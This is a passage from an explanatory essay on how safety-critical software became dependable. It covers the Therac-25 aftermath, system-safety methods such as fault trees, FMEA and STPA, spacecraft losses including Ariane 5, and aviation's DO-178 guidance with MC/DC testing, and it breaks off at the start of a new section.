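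Hospitals, which had formed a user group, pushed for many of the improvements. In March 1987 the group met with AECL and the regulators, and in a single day they agreed on a list of changes. AECL refused to let the hospitals see the source code and could not name the two outside experts who had supposedly reviewed it.

The final plan, dated 21 July 1987, included an independent circuit to stop the beam after one excessive pulse, a device to show the turntable's exact position, and an interlock to confirm that the target and cone were in place for X-rays. After any dose-related interruption, the operator would have to re-enter the whole prescription. AECL also agreed to replace the cryptic messages and make more than 20 other changes to the software.

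A further safety analysis called for ten hardware changes. An outside consultant inspected the code that controlled beam spreading and energy selection and found no path through it that would cause a failure, but could not be highly confident because the code was complex and time was short. AECL therefore returned to the principle behind the Therac-20 and added interlocks that did not depend on the computer, so that they could stop the beam if the software failed.

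### What changed in medicine

A 1990 US law required hospitals to report serious incidents to manufacturers and the FDA. The Therac-25 was one reason for concern about reporting. Another was a government study, which had found that the FDA learned of less than 1% of the deaths, serious injuries and equipment malfunctions in hospitals. According to Leveson and Turner, the FDA also extended its procedures and guidelines to cover software. In 1979, medical physicists had set up a group to work on computers in radiation therapy, and the accidents led it to intensify its efforts.

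Other habits proved harder to change. In her 2017 retrospective, Leveson called the FDA's first response impressive but its later follow-through weak, with more emphasis on reporting accidents than on preventing them. Similar radiation overdoses had continued. Developers still replaced hardware protection with software and assumed that code that had worked in one machine would be safe in another. She also criticised standards for focusing on whether code met its requirements instead of whether the requirements were safe. Logging had clearly improved. The Therac-25 had too little memory to record its actions in detail, whereas modern machines record so much that problems are hard to spot.

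In *Therac-25 Accidents* (2024), a retrospective in *Computer*, a medical physicist describes how the machine killed two patients. The article attributes the accidents to programming bugs, a badly designed interface, a confusing error message, and the machine's failure to shut down permanently after detecting a serious problem. Leveson and Turner, in their 1993 investigation for the same magazine, considered the interface a side issue. They put more weight on AECL's failure to follow up reports, its confidence in the software and in its own risk calculations, and its decision to remove the interlocks. On either account, correcting two lines of code would have left most of the problem unsolved.

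### How much the accidents can explain

The Therac-25 accidents came too late to influence how aviation began to manage its software. The industry published the first edition of its guidance, DO-178, in 1982 and the second, DO-178A, in 1985. Hager found the editing fault in April 1986, and the full investigation appeared in 1993. The accidents may have influenced later standards.

Leveson and Turner point out that it was also an unusual software accident, because both known faults were coding errors, and requirements flaws are more common. A developer who learned from the case only to avoid race conditions and one-byte counters would have learned little about getting requirements right.

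There were few other accidents to learn from. In *Computer-related accidental death*, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie (1994) collected cases in which a computer had played some part in an accidental death. He found more than a thousand deaths by the early 1990s, but attributed no more than about 3% of them to software errors. Far more involved the interaction between people and computers, in hospitals, aircraft, factories and military operations, and design faults alone seldom explained a death.

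Such a count depends heavily on what it includes. The trade magazine Baseline's list of deaths linked to software includes 3 from the Therac-25 and 28 from a Patriot missile battery's failure to detect an incoming missile in 1991. It also includes all 225 deaths in the 1997 crash of a Korean airliner, because a software problem had impaired a radar system that might have prevented the crash. A jury held the maker of the flight-management system 17% responsible for a 1995 crash in Colombia that killed 159 people, but there is no clear way to say how many of those deaths to attribute to software.

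MacKenzie considered his data inadequate and called for systematic collection. The Therac-25 shows why such data was hard to collect. AECL denied that its machine had caused the first Yakima injury, and the hospital recorded the cause as unknown until a second patient developed the same striped burn a year later. If Hager had given up trying to reproduce Malfunction 54, the Tyler deaths might have stayed unexplained. Software errors probably caused more deaths than anyone could document, although there is no sign of undocumented deaths on the scale of those from boiler explosions.

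A few accidents can still change behaviour if they frighten people. MacKenzie suggested that believing a computer is safe may make it dangerous, because people relax their precautions, and that believing it is dangerous may make it safer. AECL is a good example of the first effect. The Therac-25 accidents could plausibly have had the second effect by keeping later developers cautious, but this is hard to test because we can't observe the accidents that caution prevented.

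Most of the lessons were already known. Leveson and Turner observe that a design in which one failure can cause an accident violates basic principles of system engineering, and that standards for safety-critical military projects already required developers to record and track hazards. Engineers had these methods before the first patient was hurt, but AECL had not applied them to its software.

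## The view that older system-safety methods supplied the missing experience

The methods that AECL had neglected came largely from work on ballistic missiles. Another possible explanation for software's progress is that its developers, who had little experience of their own, could borrow from engineers who already practiced system safety. These engineers had learned to identify the hazards in new machines early, before anyone got hurt, and to design the whole system to remove or contain them.

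### Missiles without pilots

Leveson (2013), in *An Introduction to System Safety*, traces the discipline to the Atlas and Titan missiles of the 1950s. Each engineer was responsible for the reliability of one component, and problems between components went unnoticed. Within 18 months of the US Air Force putting 71 Atlas F missiles into service, four blew up in their silos during tests. The air force had usually blamed accidents on pilots, but could not do so with unpiloted missiles. Investigators traced many of the early losses to faults in design, operations and management.

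Minuteman, a later missile, was the first weapon whose contract required a formal system safety programme. *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) credits Bell Laboratories with developing the fault tree for Minuteman in the early 1960s. The Defense Department issued a general standard, MIL-STD-882, in 1969. NASA built a similar programme, with many of the same engineers and companies, after a fire killed three Apollo astronauts in 1967.

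Missile engineers had much the same lack of experience that software developers would have later, because each new missile used untried technology. According to *The History of System Safety*, the fly-fix-fly routine, in which engineers fixed problems after flights revealed them, was unacceptable for nuclear weapons and space travel, which had to be safe the first time.

Other industries also contributed methods, such as the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), which chemical engineers developed. *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) describes a team of five or six people who ask how a system might deviate from its design and what would happen if it did.

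Leveson argued for applying system safety to software in *Software Safety: Why, What, and How* (1986), a survey for computer scientists that appeared while hospitals were still using the Therac-25. *System Safety in Computer-Controlled Automotive Systems* describes the method she later developed from this idea. The method calls for developers to identify what the software must never do and design against it, instead of trying to make the program correct and assuming that it will then be safe.

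### From accident to constraint

For a radiation therapy machine, a hazard analysis might go like this:

1. Name the accident. A patient receives a massive overdose.
2. Find the hazardous states. The high-current beam is on with no target in its path.
3. Work back to the causes. The turntable may stick, or the software may choose the wrong beam.
4. Write a safety constraint. The machine must never produce the high-current beam unless the target is in place.

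Designers then try to remove the hazard, and control it if they can't. Under MIL-STD-882, analysts start this work when the machine is only a concept, repeat it for the complete design, and then examine each subsystem, including the software. A constraint on the whole machine becomes a set of requirements for its parts. Starting early matters because, by one estimate cited by Leveson, engineers make 70 to 90% of the decisions that affect safety early in the design.

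### A fault tree with and without an interlock

A fault tree branches down from the hazard to its possible causes. Analysts join causes with "or" where any one is enough, and with "and" where several must occur together. They then list the smallest combinations of events that can produce the hazard.

In a simplified radiation machine, with invented probabilities, the high-current beam can reach a patient in two ways. In one treatment in 10,000, a software error sets the turntable wrongly and also defeats the software's own check. In one treatment in 100,000, the turntable sticks, and the software fails to detect this one time in 100.

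Now add a hardware interlock that checks the turntable's position and fails one time in 1,000. An overdose now requires the interlock to fail as well:

| Cause | Overdoses per treatment without the interlock | Overdoses per treatment with the interlock |
|---|---|---|
| Software error | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁷ |
| Stuck turntable and failed software check | 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁷ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻¹⁰ |
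| Total | about 10⁻⁴ | about 10⁻⁷ |

At 10,000 treatments a year, the first machine would overdose about one patient a year and the second about one in 1,000 years.

The tree is useful even if the designer doesn't know how often the software will err. It shows that a single software error can kill someone in the first machine, while in the second, two separate things have to go wrong.

AECL excluded programming errors from its fault tree. Doing the same here removes the first row of the table, and the machine without an interlock then appears to cause one overdose in 10 million treatments. The machine with an interlock really is about that safe, so the interlock looks like a waste of money. The calculation can also overstate the interlock's value. If the interlock relied on the same position switch as the software, one broken switch could defeat both, and multiplying their failure probabilities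 would be wrong.

### Unsafe commands from working parts

In another common method, failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), analysts list the components, ask how each could fail, and trace the effects up through the system. Like fault trees, FMEA suits machines that fail because a part breaks. Thomas argues in *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis* that the traditional techniques overlook flawed requirements and harmful interactions between components.

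Leveson (2019), in *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War*, describes an incident involving navy aircraft that were ferrying missiles. As part of a planned test, a pilot aimed at the aircraft in front and fired a dummy missile. Apparently nobody knew that the software would substitute another missile if the chosen one was badly placed. An antenna stood between the dummy and the target, so the software fired a live missile instead, even though no component had failed.

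Leveson therefore treats safety as a problem of control. Analysts draw the system as a set of controllers, which may be people, programs or organisations, that send commands and receive feedback. They then use Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Leveson has developed since 2004, to ask when each command would be dangerous. Sulaman and colleagues list four possibilities:

- The controller does not give a command that safety requires.
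- It gives an unsafe command.
- It gives a command too early, too late or out of order.
- It stops a command too soon or continues it for too long.

The analysts then work out what could cause each unsafe command, such as a controller having an incorrect model of what the machine is doing.

The loss of the Mars Polar Lander in December 1999 shows how this works. The lander's software had to turn off the descent engines within 50 milliseconds of touchdown, or the craft might tip over. A missing or late command was therefore dangerous, and so was an early one. Sensors in the legs detected touchdown, but they also produced a brief false signal when the legs unfolded during the descent. Engineers knew about this signal, but the software requirements did not describe it. According to Leveson's *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents*, the software most likely mistook the signal for touchdown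 and cut the engines 40 metres above the ground, so that the lander hit the surface at 22 metres per second.

After the loss, NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory listed the hazards for each stage of the landing. The list included premature engine shutdown, but the only hazard it gave for software, at every stage, was "Flight software fails to execute properly". Designers can do little with a warning that general, but they could have acted on one that the software might turn off the engines too early. An analyst could include that event in a fault tree, but STPA has the advantage that its questions lead directly to it.

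### The evidence on requirements

The case for these methods depends heavily on Leveson's finding that almost all software-related accidents involve requirements flaws. In one of her examples, a test pilot commanded an F-16 to raise its landing gear while it was on the runway. The computer did so because its requirements did not include a check for weight on the wheels. Another aircraft's software kept the load balanced by releasing bombs and empty fuel tanks, and would do so even when the aircraft was upside down.

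The best numbers come from Robyn Lutz, who examined 387 software errors that testers found in the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. The errors that threatened safety arose most often from gaps between the written requirements and what the system needed, or from misunderstandings about how the software connected to the rest of the system. Testers found these errors late, during system integration, and programmers had probably removed many coding errors by then, so her figures are better evidence of which errors survive to that stage than of which errors programmers make.

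Leveson also compared five spacecraft accidents from the late 1990s. Nobody died in them, but system safety covers lost missions as well as lost lives.

| Mission | Date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Ariane 5 rocket | June 1996 | Guidance software from an older rocket shut down, and the rocket broke up |
| SOHO solar observatory | June 1998 | Errors in changed procedures and in operating the craft cut off contact for four months |
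| Titan rocket with Milstar satellite | April 1999 | An engineer entered a wrong constant, and the satellite reached a useless orbit |
| Mars Climate Orbiter | September 1999 | Ground software used imperial instead of metric units, and the craft flew too low into the atmosphere |
| Mars Polar Lander | December 1999 | Software probably turned off the engines too early |

Leveson thinks the software did what its designers intended in every case except perhaps the Titan launch. The Climate Orbiter may be another exception. Its developers said that the specification required metric units, but that they had replaced an equation without noticing the conversion factor in the old one. If so, the code failed to meet its requirements. In another account, the laboratory was at fault because it never specified the units.

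The organisations had as much in common as the software. Before the Titan launch, an engineer noticed that the rocket's software was not sensing the Earth's rotation properly. She left a voicemail for colleagues in Denver and emailed her supervisor, who was on vacation, but nobody resolved the problem before the launch. The programme's risk analysts had relied on experience in the way that system safety was supposed to correct. They had considered only problems from earlier launches, and because entering constants had never caused trouble, they rated it low risk.

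### Old software on a new rocket

The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) reconstructed the rocket's loss. Ariane 5's guidance units used nearly the same software as Ariane 4's, including a routine that aligned them before launch. On Ariane 4, this routine kept running briefly after lift-off so that the crew could halt the countdown late and restart it without repeating an alignment that took 45 minutes or more. The crew used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 did not need the feature, but its developers left it in, and the routine ran for about the first 40 seconds of flight.

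The routine calculated a value that depended on horizontal speed and converted it from a 64-bit number to a 16-bit one, which cannot exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed five times as fast as Ariane 4, and after about 37 seconds the value exceeded that limit. The specification required the unit's processor to shut down after any such error, on the assumption that the hardware had failed and a backup could take over. But the backup unit ran the same software and had shut down a fraction of a second earlier. The active unit sent out diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data. The computer then swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go, and the rocket veered off course and broke up.

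Engineers had looked for this kind of error and identified seven variables that might not fit, but they protected only four to limit the processor's workload. They reasoned that the other three, including the one that caused the failure, had physical limits or large safety margins, which was true for the speeds that Ariane 4 could reach. The project's partners had agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the guidance unit's requirements, and nobody tested the unit on it. The board concluded that a ground test with simulated flight data would have exposed the problem.

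### Thirty years later

Leveson's assessments suggest that software developers had not thoroughly absorbed system safety. In 2017, she judged that not much had changed in the 30 years since the Therac-25. Researchers had proposed many ways to check that software meets its requirements, but few ways to find the requirements that matter for safety. Developers often wrote specifications as an afterthought, and she thought creating software before identifying its safety requirements should count as malpractice. In her spacecraft study, she had observed that software engineers almost never learn the principles of safe design.

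This counts against the view that system safety explains software's good record, because methods that most developers did not use cannot have kept most software safe. They may have mattered more in projects where systems engineers had firm control. Leveson cites the Space Shuttle's flight software, whose developers analysed its requirements carefully and which had very few errors in flight. She also calls system safety extremely effective at reducing accidents in complex systems, but gives no figures to support this.

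Leveson's model of good practice is SUBSAFE, the US Navy programme with the long record of avoiding submarine losses. It accepts only what the navy calls Objective Quality Evidence. An engineer could submit a pressure test or an inspection record, but not a predicted overdose rate like the ones in the table above. Where nobody can determine accurate probabilities, Leveson recommends designing for the worst case. SUBSAFE mainly aims to keep water out of submarines and get them to the surface if they flood. Its approach may suit software less well, because a pressure test covers much more of what a hull must withstand than a software test covers of what a program may encounter.

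### What the analysts miss

A hazard analysis can find only the hazards that analysts can imagine. Leveson accepts much of this criticism. She warns that complex systems can behave in ways that nobody anticipates and recommends simpler designs as well as stronger methods of analysis. Ariane 5 shows another weakness, because its engineers considered the right variable but dismissed it because of a wrong assumption.

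Leveson and colleagues compared STPA with aviation's recommended process on an aircraft's wheel brakes. They reported that STPA found hazards the recommended process had omitted, especially those involving software and people. Leveson invented STPA, so independent comparisons carry more weight.

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner ran an experiment with 21 students in three groups. Each group applied each of the three methods to a different system: train doors, anti-lock brakes or an aircraft collision-warning system.

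| Method | Average share of the safety requirements found | Average share of the types of requirement found | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 60% | 94 minutes |
| Fault trees | 23% | 30% | 88 minutes |

STPA found the most requirements but took the longest, and per minute of work it found only about 10% more than FMEA. The students had little experience of safety analysis, and there were only three group reports for each method. The shares in the first column add up to 100%, so they divide the combined findings among the methods and do not measure how many requirements all three missed.

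Sulaman and colleagues found less difference when they compared STPA with FMEA on a car's collision-avoidance system. They found 22 hazards with STPA and 21 with FMEA. STPA gave more detailed causes, particularly for communication errors, but FMEA found eight hazards that STPA missed. Neither method found a hazard caused by human error, perhaps because the system needed little human input.

The researchers counted 30 different hazards, 13 of which both methods found. Ecologists use this kind of overlap between two separate catches to estimate the size of an animal population. The same calculation gives 22 × 21 ÷ 13, or about 36 hazards, which would mean that both methods missed about six. The estimate assumes that the two searches were independent. Both methods probably found the obvious hazards and missed some of the same obscure ones, so the true number missed is likely to be higher.

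## The view that standards and independent approval built the profession

Another explanation is that the industry wrote down what careful developers already did, made it a condition of approval, and had people outside the development team check the results. Civil aviation did this earlier and more thoroughly than most industries, through its DO-178 guidance.

### From best practice to objectives

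Aircraft makers began to install software in the 1970s. By the end of the decade, regulators needed industry-accepted guidance for deciding whether this software was airworthy (Aviation Today, 2005). In May 1980, the association of US companies and government agencies now called RTCA set up a committee to write it. Its European counterpart, EUROCAE, had its own document ready that October but held it back so that the two organizations could agree on a common text. RTCA published DO-178 in January 1982, and EUROCAE published its version, ED-12, shortly afterwards. This account comes from an appendix to RTCA's *Software Considerations in Airborne Systems and Equipment Certification* (1992), the edition known as DO-178B.

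*Object-oriented Software Considerations in Airborne Systems and Equipment Certification* (Elliott, 2011), a presentation by a Boeing engineer, describes the first edition of DO-178 as a set of best practices. It sorted software into critical, essential and non-essential categories. Developers were expected to meet its intent, but it set no specific objectives, and they could not tell which documents the authorities would want to see. Rapita Systems, which sells testing tools, by contrast calls the first edition prescriptive and credits the next one, DO-178A, with linking the amount of work to how critical the software was.

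DO-178A came out in 1985, with much stricter demands on process and documentation. Many companies were then new to aircraft software, and Elliott says they did not understand how to satisfy it. Whole projects failed because applicants and authorities had different ideas of what it required, and authorities in different regions applied it differently. In early 1989, the FAA asked RTCA for another revision. Software technology had advanced in ways the previous committee had not foreseen, and people were interpreting some crucial parts of the text differently.

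The new committee's instructions help explain why it moved from prescribed steps to objectives. It had to allow for methods that were still changing and for development sequences other than the one DO-178A implied, and to write criteria that let developers demonstrate compliance objectively. DO-178B, a complete rewrite, therefore defines objectives, which are results a developer must show, such as tests that cover every requirement. It describes a way to reach each one, but developers may propose another. The change was only partial, since most objectives still concern how developers produce and check software, and RTCA itself called the document "process-oriented".

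More than 200 people took part in the joint effort, mostly from aircraft makers, their suppliers and regulators. A Boeing engineer and a British regulator chaired it. The membership list includes Nancy Leveson and Bev Littlewood. George Finelli, co-author of the 1993 NASA calculation on the limits of testing, helped lead the group on verification. Some of the best-known sceptics were involved in writing the guidance, though the list doesn't show how much influence they had.

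RTCA is not a government body, so its documents, including DO-178B, are only recommendations. DO-178B carried regulatory weight because the FAA accepted it as "a means, but not the only means" of getting software approved, and in practice it became the main one.

### One cockpit display

*Safety and commercial realities in an avionics application* (Kesseler and van de Sluis, 1998) describes how a Dutch aerospace laboratory applied DO-178B to a real product. The laboratory's module collected about 100 flight measurements from ten sensors, checked them and sent them to the pilots' displays.

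Safety analysts start with the aircraft and ask what would happen if one of its functions failed or gave wrong results. The answer sets the software's assurance level, a grade from A to E that determines how much evidence it needs. Level A is for software that could contribute to a catastrophe, B for hazardous conditions, C for major ones, D for minor ones and E for software with no effect on safety. Pilots flying in cloud depend on their instruments to know the aircraft's orientation, so the software that handled pitch, roll and heading was level A. The software for flight plans was level D.

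The developers then write plans for development, verification, quality assurance and version control, and a summary for the authority of how they will comply. Next, they turn what the system has to do into software requirements, and the requirements into a design and code.

The Dutch module compared readings from pairs of independent sensors. Suppose it has to warn the pilots when two sensors disagree about pitch. A high-level software requirement would specify how large the disagreement must be, and how long it must last, to trigger the warning. Low-level requirements would add enough detail for a programmer to write the code. Traceability means recording links from each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. A reviewer can follow these links forward to find requirements that nobody implemented, or back to find code that matches no requirement.

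Designers sometimes add a "derived" requirement, one that doesn't come from a higher-level requirement. For example, they might smooth the sensor readings to prevent false warnings. They have to refer such requirements to the safety analysts, because a change like smoothing could also delay a genuine warning.

Testers write their tests from the requirements and include both normal and abnormal inputs. They also measure structural coverage, which is how much of the code's structure the tests have exercised. Brosgol and Comar (2010), in *DO-178C*, give four possible reasons why some code never ran: a requirement is missing, a test is missing, the code serves no purpose and should be removed, or the code is deliberately switched off in this version. In the last case, the developers must show that it will stay off.

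For many objectives, someone other than the developer must do the checking. The Dutch laboratory set up a separate verification group, whose leader could report to company management without going through the project.

Brosgol and Comar also list how many objectives apply at each level. The table below combines some of their categories.

| Objectives concerning | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
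|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 7 | 7 | 7 | 2 |
| Development | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Checks of requirements, design and code | 27 | 27 | 21 | 4 |
| Tests, and checks that the tests are adequate | 13 | 12 | 11 | 4 |
| Version control, quality assurance and contact with the authority | 12 | 12 | 11 | 11 |
| Total | 66 | 65 | 57 | 28 |
| Of these, number requiring independence | 25 | 14 | 2 | 2 |

Levels A and B differ by only one objective, a stricter rule for structural coverage. They differ more in who does the checking, since level A requires independence for 25 objectives and level B for 14. At level D, nobody has to review the source code.

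DO-178C, published in December 2011, kept this scheme with modest changes. AdaCore's *What is DO-178C?* describes a new objective for level A software. If the compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions, produces instructions that developers cannot trace back to the source, they must verify those instructions separately.

The Dutch project was less orderly than the guidance suggests. The customer was still deciding what the system should do, and the team accommodated about 150 changes to its requirements. To keep up, the laboratory merged its development and verification staff and delivered four early versions that had not been formally verified. Much documentation and testing remained. Kesseler and van de Sluis expected this work to lead to a new version of the software, which might invalidate flight trials the customer had already completed.

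The project also showed some benefits of the extra checks. The team examined a commercial tool for enforcing coding rules and found that its supplier, which had sold it to hundreds of customers over at least five years, did not keep proper track of versions. Kesseler and van de Sluis concluded that a first-time developer could work out a compliant process from DO-178B without outside help, although their own module had not yet been certified. If they were right, DO-178B had cleared up some of the confusion around DO-178A.

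### Four tests for one decision

At level C, the tests must run every statement in the program. At level B, they must also make every decision come out both true and false. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC, which requires the tests to show that each condition within a decision can change the result on its own.

Chilenski (2001), in *An Investigation of Three Forms of the Modified Condition Decision Coverage (MCDC)*, uses the decision "A and (B or C)" as an example. This could represent a rule that an aircraft's software allows reverse thrust only if the pilot asks for it (A) and either there is weight on the wheels (B) or the wheels are spinning (C). Four tests are enough for MCDC. Each is named by the values of A, B and C in order, with T for true and F for false.

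| Test | A: pilot asks | B: weight on wheels | C: wheels spinning | Reverse thrust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTF | True | True | False | Allowed |
| FTF | False | True | False | Refused |
| TFF | True | False | False | Refused |
| TFT | True | False | True | Allowed |

TTF and FTF differ only in A but give different results, so A can affect the decision on its own. The same is true of B in TTF and TFF, and of C in TFT and TFF.

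The first two tests would satisfy level B, because the decision is true in one and false in the other. But C is false in both, so code that left out the check for spinning wheels would pass both tests and fail TFT.

MC/DC generally needs at least *n* + 1 tests for a decision with *n* conditions, while trying every combination takes 2ⁿ. For three conditions, that means 4 tests instead of 8, but the gap grows quickly. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) gives the example of a decision with 36 inputs, tested at 100 tests a second. Trying all 2³⁶ combinations, or about 69 billion, would take almost 22 years, while the 37 tests needed for MC/DC would take less than half a second. Decisions this large do occur, though rarely. Of about 20,000 logical expressions in the level A software of five aircraft units, 81% had a single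 condition and two had 36 or more.

Using fewer tests can leave errors undetected. If the programmer wrote the decision to allow reverse thrust when exactly one of B and C is true, instead of at least one, the software would still pass all four tests. But it would refuse reverse thrust when the wheels are both loaded and spinning, as they are in an ordinary landing.

Real testers would probably catch this, because they have to write tests from the requirements, and an ordinary landing is an obvious case to test. Hayhurst and colleagues stress that coverage is for measuring tests, not designing them. Someone who writes tests by reading the code tends to treat whatever the code does as correct, and cannot notice a requirement the programmer left out.

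### What the coverage rule is for

Rushby finds three purposes in the MC/DC rule. The obvious one is to make testing thorough. The second is to force developers to write detailed requirements, because tests based on the requirements can exercise every branch of the code only if the requirements describe nearly all of those branches. The third is to expose unreachable code, which no test based on a requirement will run. Such code is a risk because it may turn out to be reachable in circumstances that nobody anticipated.

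In his slides *Scientific Certification*, Rushby mentions a view that the real benefit of a test coverage rule is the detailed requirements. He also shows how a developer could satisfy the rule and gain little from it. In his example, autopilots work in pairs. The active unit applies complicated rules before it enters a mode for controlling roll, while the standby unit copies its partner. A program that generates tests automatically will look for the shortest route into roll mode, so it puts the unit on standby and tells it to follow its partner, which skips the complicated rules. Tests produced this way can reach full coverage and still be very poor at finding errors.

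Many developers resented the rule. Hayhurst and Veerhusen's *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* reports an industry survey in which many respondents called the rule difficult to meet and exorbitantly expensive. Outsiders had little data to judge whether it was worth the cost.

In *An Empirical Evaluation of the MCDC Coverage Criterion*, Dupuy and Leveson (2000) provided some evidence from about 6,000 lines of code that controlled a scientific satellite's orientation. They first tested whether the software did its job, then added tests until they met the MC/DC rule. Most of the code that the first tests missed was for handling errors, such as faulty sensor data. The added tests found important errors that the first tests could not have detected, including some that a weaker coverage rule would also have missed. The analysis also exposed unreachable code, which the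 team removed. Coverage testing took about 40% of the total testing time.

This was a single program, and Dupuy and Leveson called for more studies. They also pointed out that the rule has no direct connection with hazards. Within a level A program, it requires the same effort for a harmless decision as for one that could crash the aircraft.

### Who approves the software

The FAA certifies complete aircraft, engines and propellers rather than software alone, because dangerous situations often arise from unexpected interactions between systems that seemed separate. The manufacturer and the FAA first agree on which rules apply, and the manufacturer then proposes how it will meet them.

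Checking 66 objectives for every level A program takes far more people than the FAA employs, so it delegates much of the work to designated engineering representatives. The FAA approves these engineers, but the manufacturers usually employ them. They follow a project from the beginning and review it at four stages. They look at the plans first, then the requirements, design and code while these are still in progress, then the testing, and finally the complete evidence. An early review lets developers correct a bad plan before they build on it.

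These representatives judge the work of the companies that pay them, and Rushby acknowledges that this can look like a "fox guarding the henhouse". Defenders of the arrangement usually argue that the representatives know their own systems better than any outsider could, and that far fewer people would be checking without them. Those are good arguments, but an employee who has to delay an employer's aircraft is still under pressure.

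Other arrangements also have problems. Rushby notes that manufacturers have outsourced a lot of software to companies whose representatives are outside consultants. Consultants may depend less on one employer, but may also lack the informal knowledge that makes an in-house representative useful. In the Dutch project, the national authority delegated some technical work to a specialised company. European authorities, unlike the FAA, charge applicants for their services.

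The representatives also have to judge whether a requirement is detailed enough or a review careful enough, because DO-178B does not specify this. According to Brosgol and Comar, one reason for revising the standard was to reduce the number of subjective decisions that representatives had to make.

### Licensing the engineers

DO-178B sets no training requirements for personnel. In older branches of engineering, the state often licenses individual engineers, who sign designs and can lose their licences for negligent design. Several people tried to bring this system to software in the United States, with little success.

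Texas became the first state to license software engineers in 1998. The Association for Computing Machinery, a large professional society, opposed licensing because its council decided that it was premature and would not solve problems with software quality and reliability. Supporters carried on, and in 2013 the national council that prepares engineering licence examinations introduced one for software. Only 81 candidates took it in six years, and the council dropped it after April 2019.

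Demand was probably low partly because most states exempt engineers who work for manufacturers from licensing, and these companies employ many of the people who write safety-critical software. An engineer at an avionics company had little to gain from a licence that neither the employer nor the FAA required.

This outcome weakens the claim that standards and approval built a profession, at least in the sense that medicine and law are professions. American developers of flight software must follow strict rules about their products and procedures, but they don't need a personal licence, even to write level A code.

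### Graded assurance in other industries

Other industries adopted the practice of requiring more evidence where failure would do more harm. IEC 61508 is a general standard for electrical and electronic safety systems, such as those that shut down chemical plants. ISO 26262 adapts it to road vehicles, and IEC 62304 covers medical software, including software that controls radiation therapy machines.

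| Standard | First published | Industry | Grades, from least to most strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| DO-178B | 1992 | Civil aviation | E to A |
| IEC 61508 | 1998–2000 | Industrial safety systems | 1 to 4 |
| IEC 62304 | 2006 | Medical devices | A to C |
| ISO 26262 | 2011 | Road vehicles | A to D |

The letter A marks the strictest grade in aviation but the most lenient in cars and medical devices. Under IEC 62304, the grade depends mainly on how badly the software could injure someone. Under ISO 26262, it also depends on how often the dangerous situation arises and whether the driver could still regain control.

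Aviation was not the only source of these ideas. Before publishing DO-178B, RTCA compared it with a 1991 draft of the standard that became IEC 61508 and judged that DO-178B generally satisfied the draft's intent. But the two documents take different approaches. Kesseler and van de Sluis found that a later draft of the IEC standard named techniques as "highly recommended" and required developers to justify leaving any of them out. It also strongly advised against using the programming language C for the most critical software, unless developers kept to a safer subset. DO-178B does not dictate a language, and the Dutch team wrote its level A software in C because the customer insisted. The team managed the risk by writing its own rules for which parts of the language programmers could use.

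### Slow standards and minimal compliance

Committees that work by consensus change standards slowly. Nineteen years passed between DO-178B and DO-178C, and software developers changed their methods considerably in that time. For example, they took up object-oriented programming, which makes code easier to reuse but harder to analyse before it runs. NASA, Boeing and others began work on a handbook about it in 2000 and stopped in 2005. The DO-178C committee then set up its own group on the subject. Elliott recalls that the group made so little progress in two years that it needed new members and a new direction.

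A fixed standard can also require the wrong things. Rushby warns that it may require too much work on some parts of a system and too little on others. Because the standard doesn't explain why the evidence it requires should show that the system is safe, this problem may go unnoticed, and a developer who supplies everything on the list has met the standard. In his slides, Rushby summed up the thinking behind such standards as "Because we cannot demonstrate how well we've done, we'll show how hard we've tried".

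Some members of the DO-178C committee wanted a different kind of document. In 2005, Michael Holloway of NASA complained that the plan to change as little as possible would leave the standard mostly prescriptive, while other countries were moving towards standards that require an argument. Martyn Thomas, of the British software company Praxis, thought the link between a development process and the safety of the result was too weak to justify any confidence. He wanted certification to depend on a mathematically sound argument about the finished system.

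They were asking for something close to a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The committee considered rewriting DO-178B in this direction but chose what Brosgol and Comar call "minor surgery". Its members believed that the existing guidance worked, since they knew of no deaths in commercial aviation caused by level A software. They also thought that safety cases had a mixed record and tended to examine one hazard at a time, even though most accidents have several causes. Rushby gives the example of a British Nimrod military aircraft that crashed in 2006, after which an independent review found that its safety case was worthless.

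DO-178C therefore left the core text largely alone and put the new material in supplements on object-oriented programming, software generated from models, and formal methods. A separate document covers approval of the tools developers use. A new supplement can add guidance on a new technique without reopening everything else. DO-178C was still in force in June 2026, when Rapita Systems reported that no major revision was planned.

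Rushby answers the complaint that standards change slowly by arguing that airliners do too. Airliners are all fairly similar, and major innovations arrive in generations 10 or 20 years apart, so a committee has time to learn from one generation before the next. This argument is stronger for the parts of DO-178B on requirements than for those on programming and testing, where methods change much faster.

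Developers can already ask the FAA to accept a better technique as an alternative, but they must show that it achieves the intent of the objective it replaces, and DO-178B seldom states that intent. For example, a mathematical proof might check the code better than any set of tests, but a project that used one in place of MC/DC testing could lose the pressure to write detailed requirements and the search for unreachable code. The DO-178C committee's instructions included writing down the rationale for each objective, which should make such substitutions easier to judge.

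On minimal compliance, Rushby points out that only a few companies make aircraft systems. Most have long experience and take safety seriously enough to follow the purpose of the guidance as well as its wording, and aircraft makers have traditionally supervised their suppliers closely. His point is reassuring about those companies, but it implies that much of the credit belongs to their habits and experience, which a newcomer cannot acquire by meeting the guidance's 66 objectives.

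## The view that ordinary engineering, backups and caution explain the record

If safe flight software owes much to the habits of experienced companies, perhaps no special method was decisive. On this view, software became dependable as other products did, through careful management, testing, repair and generous safety margins. Engineers also introduced it slowly and kept other protection in place in case it failed.

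### Reliable without proof

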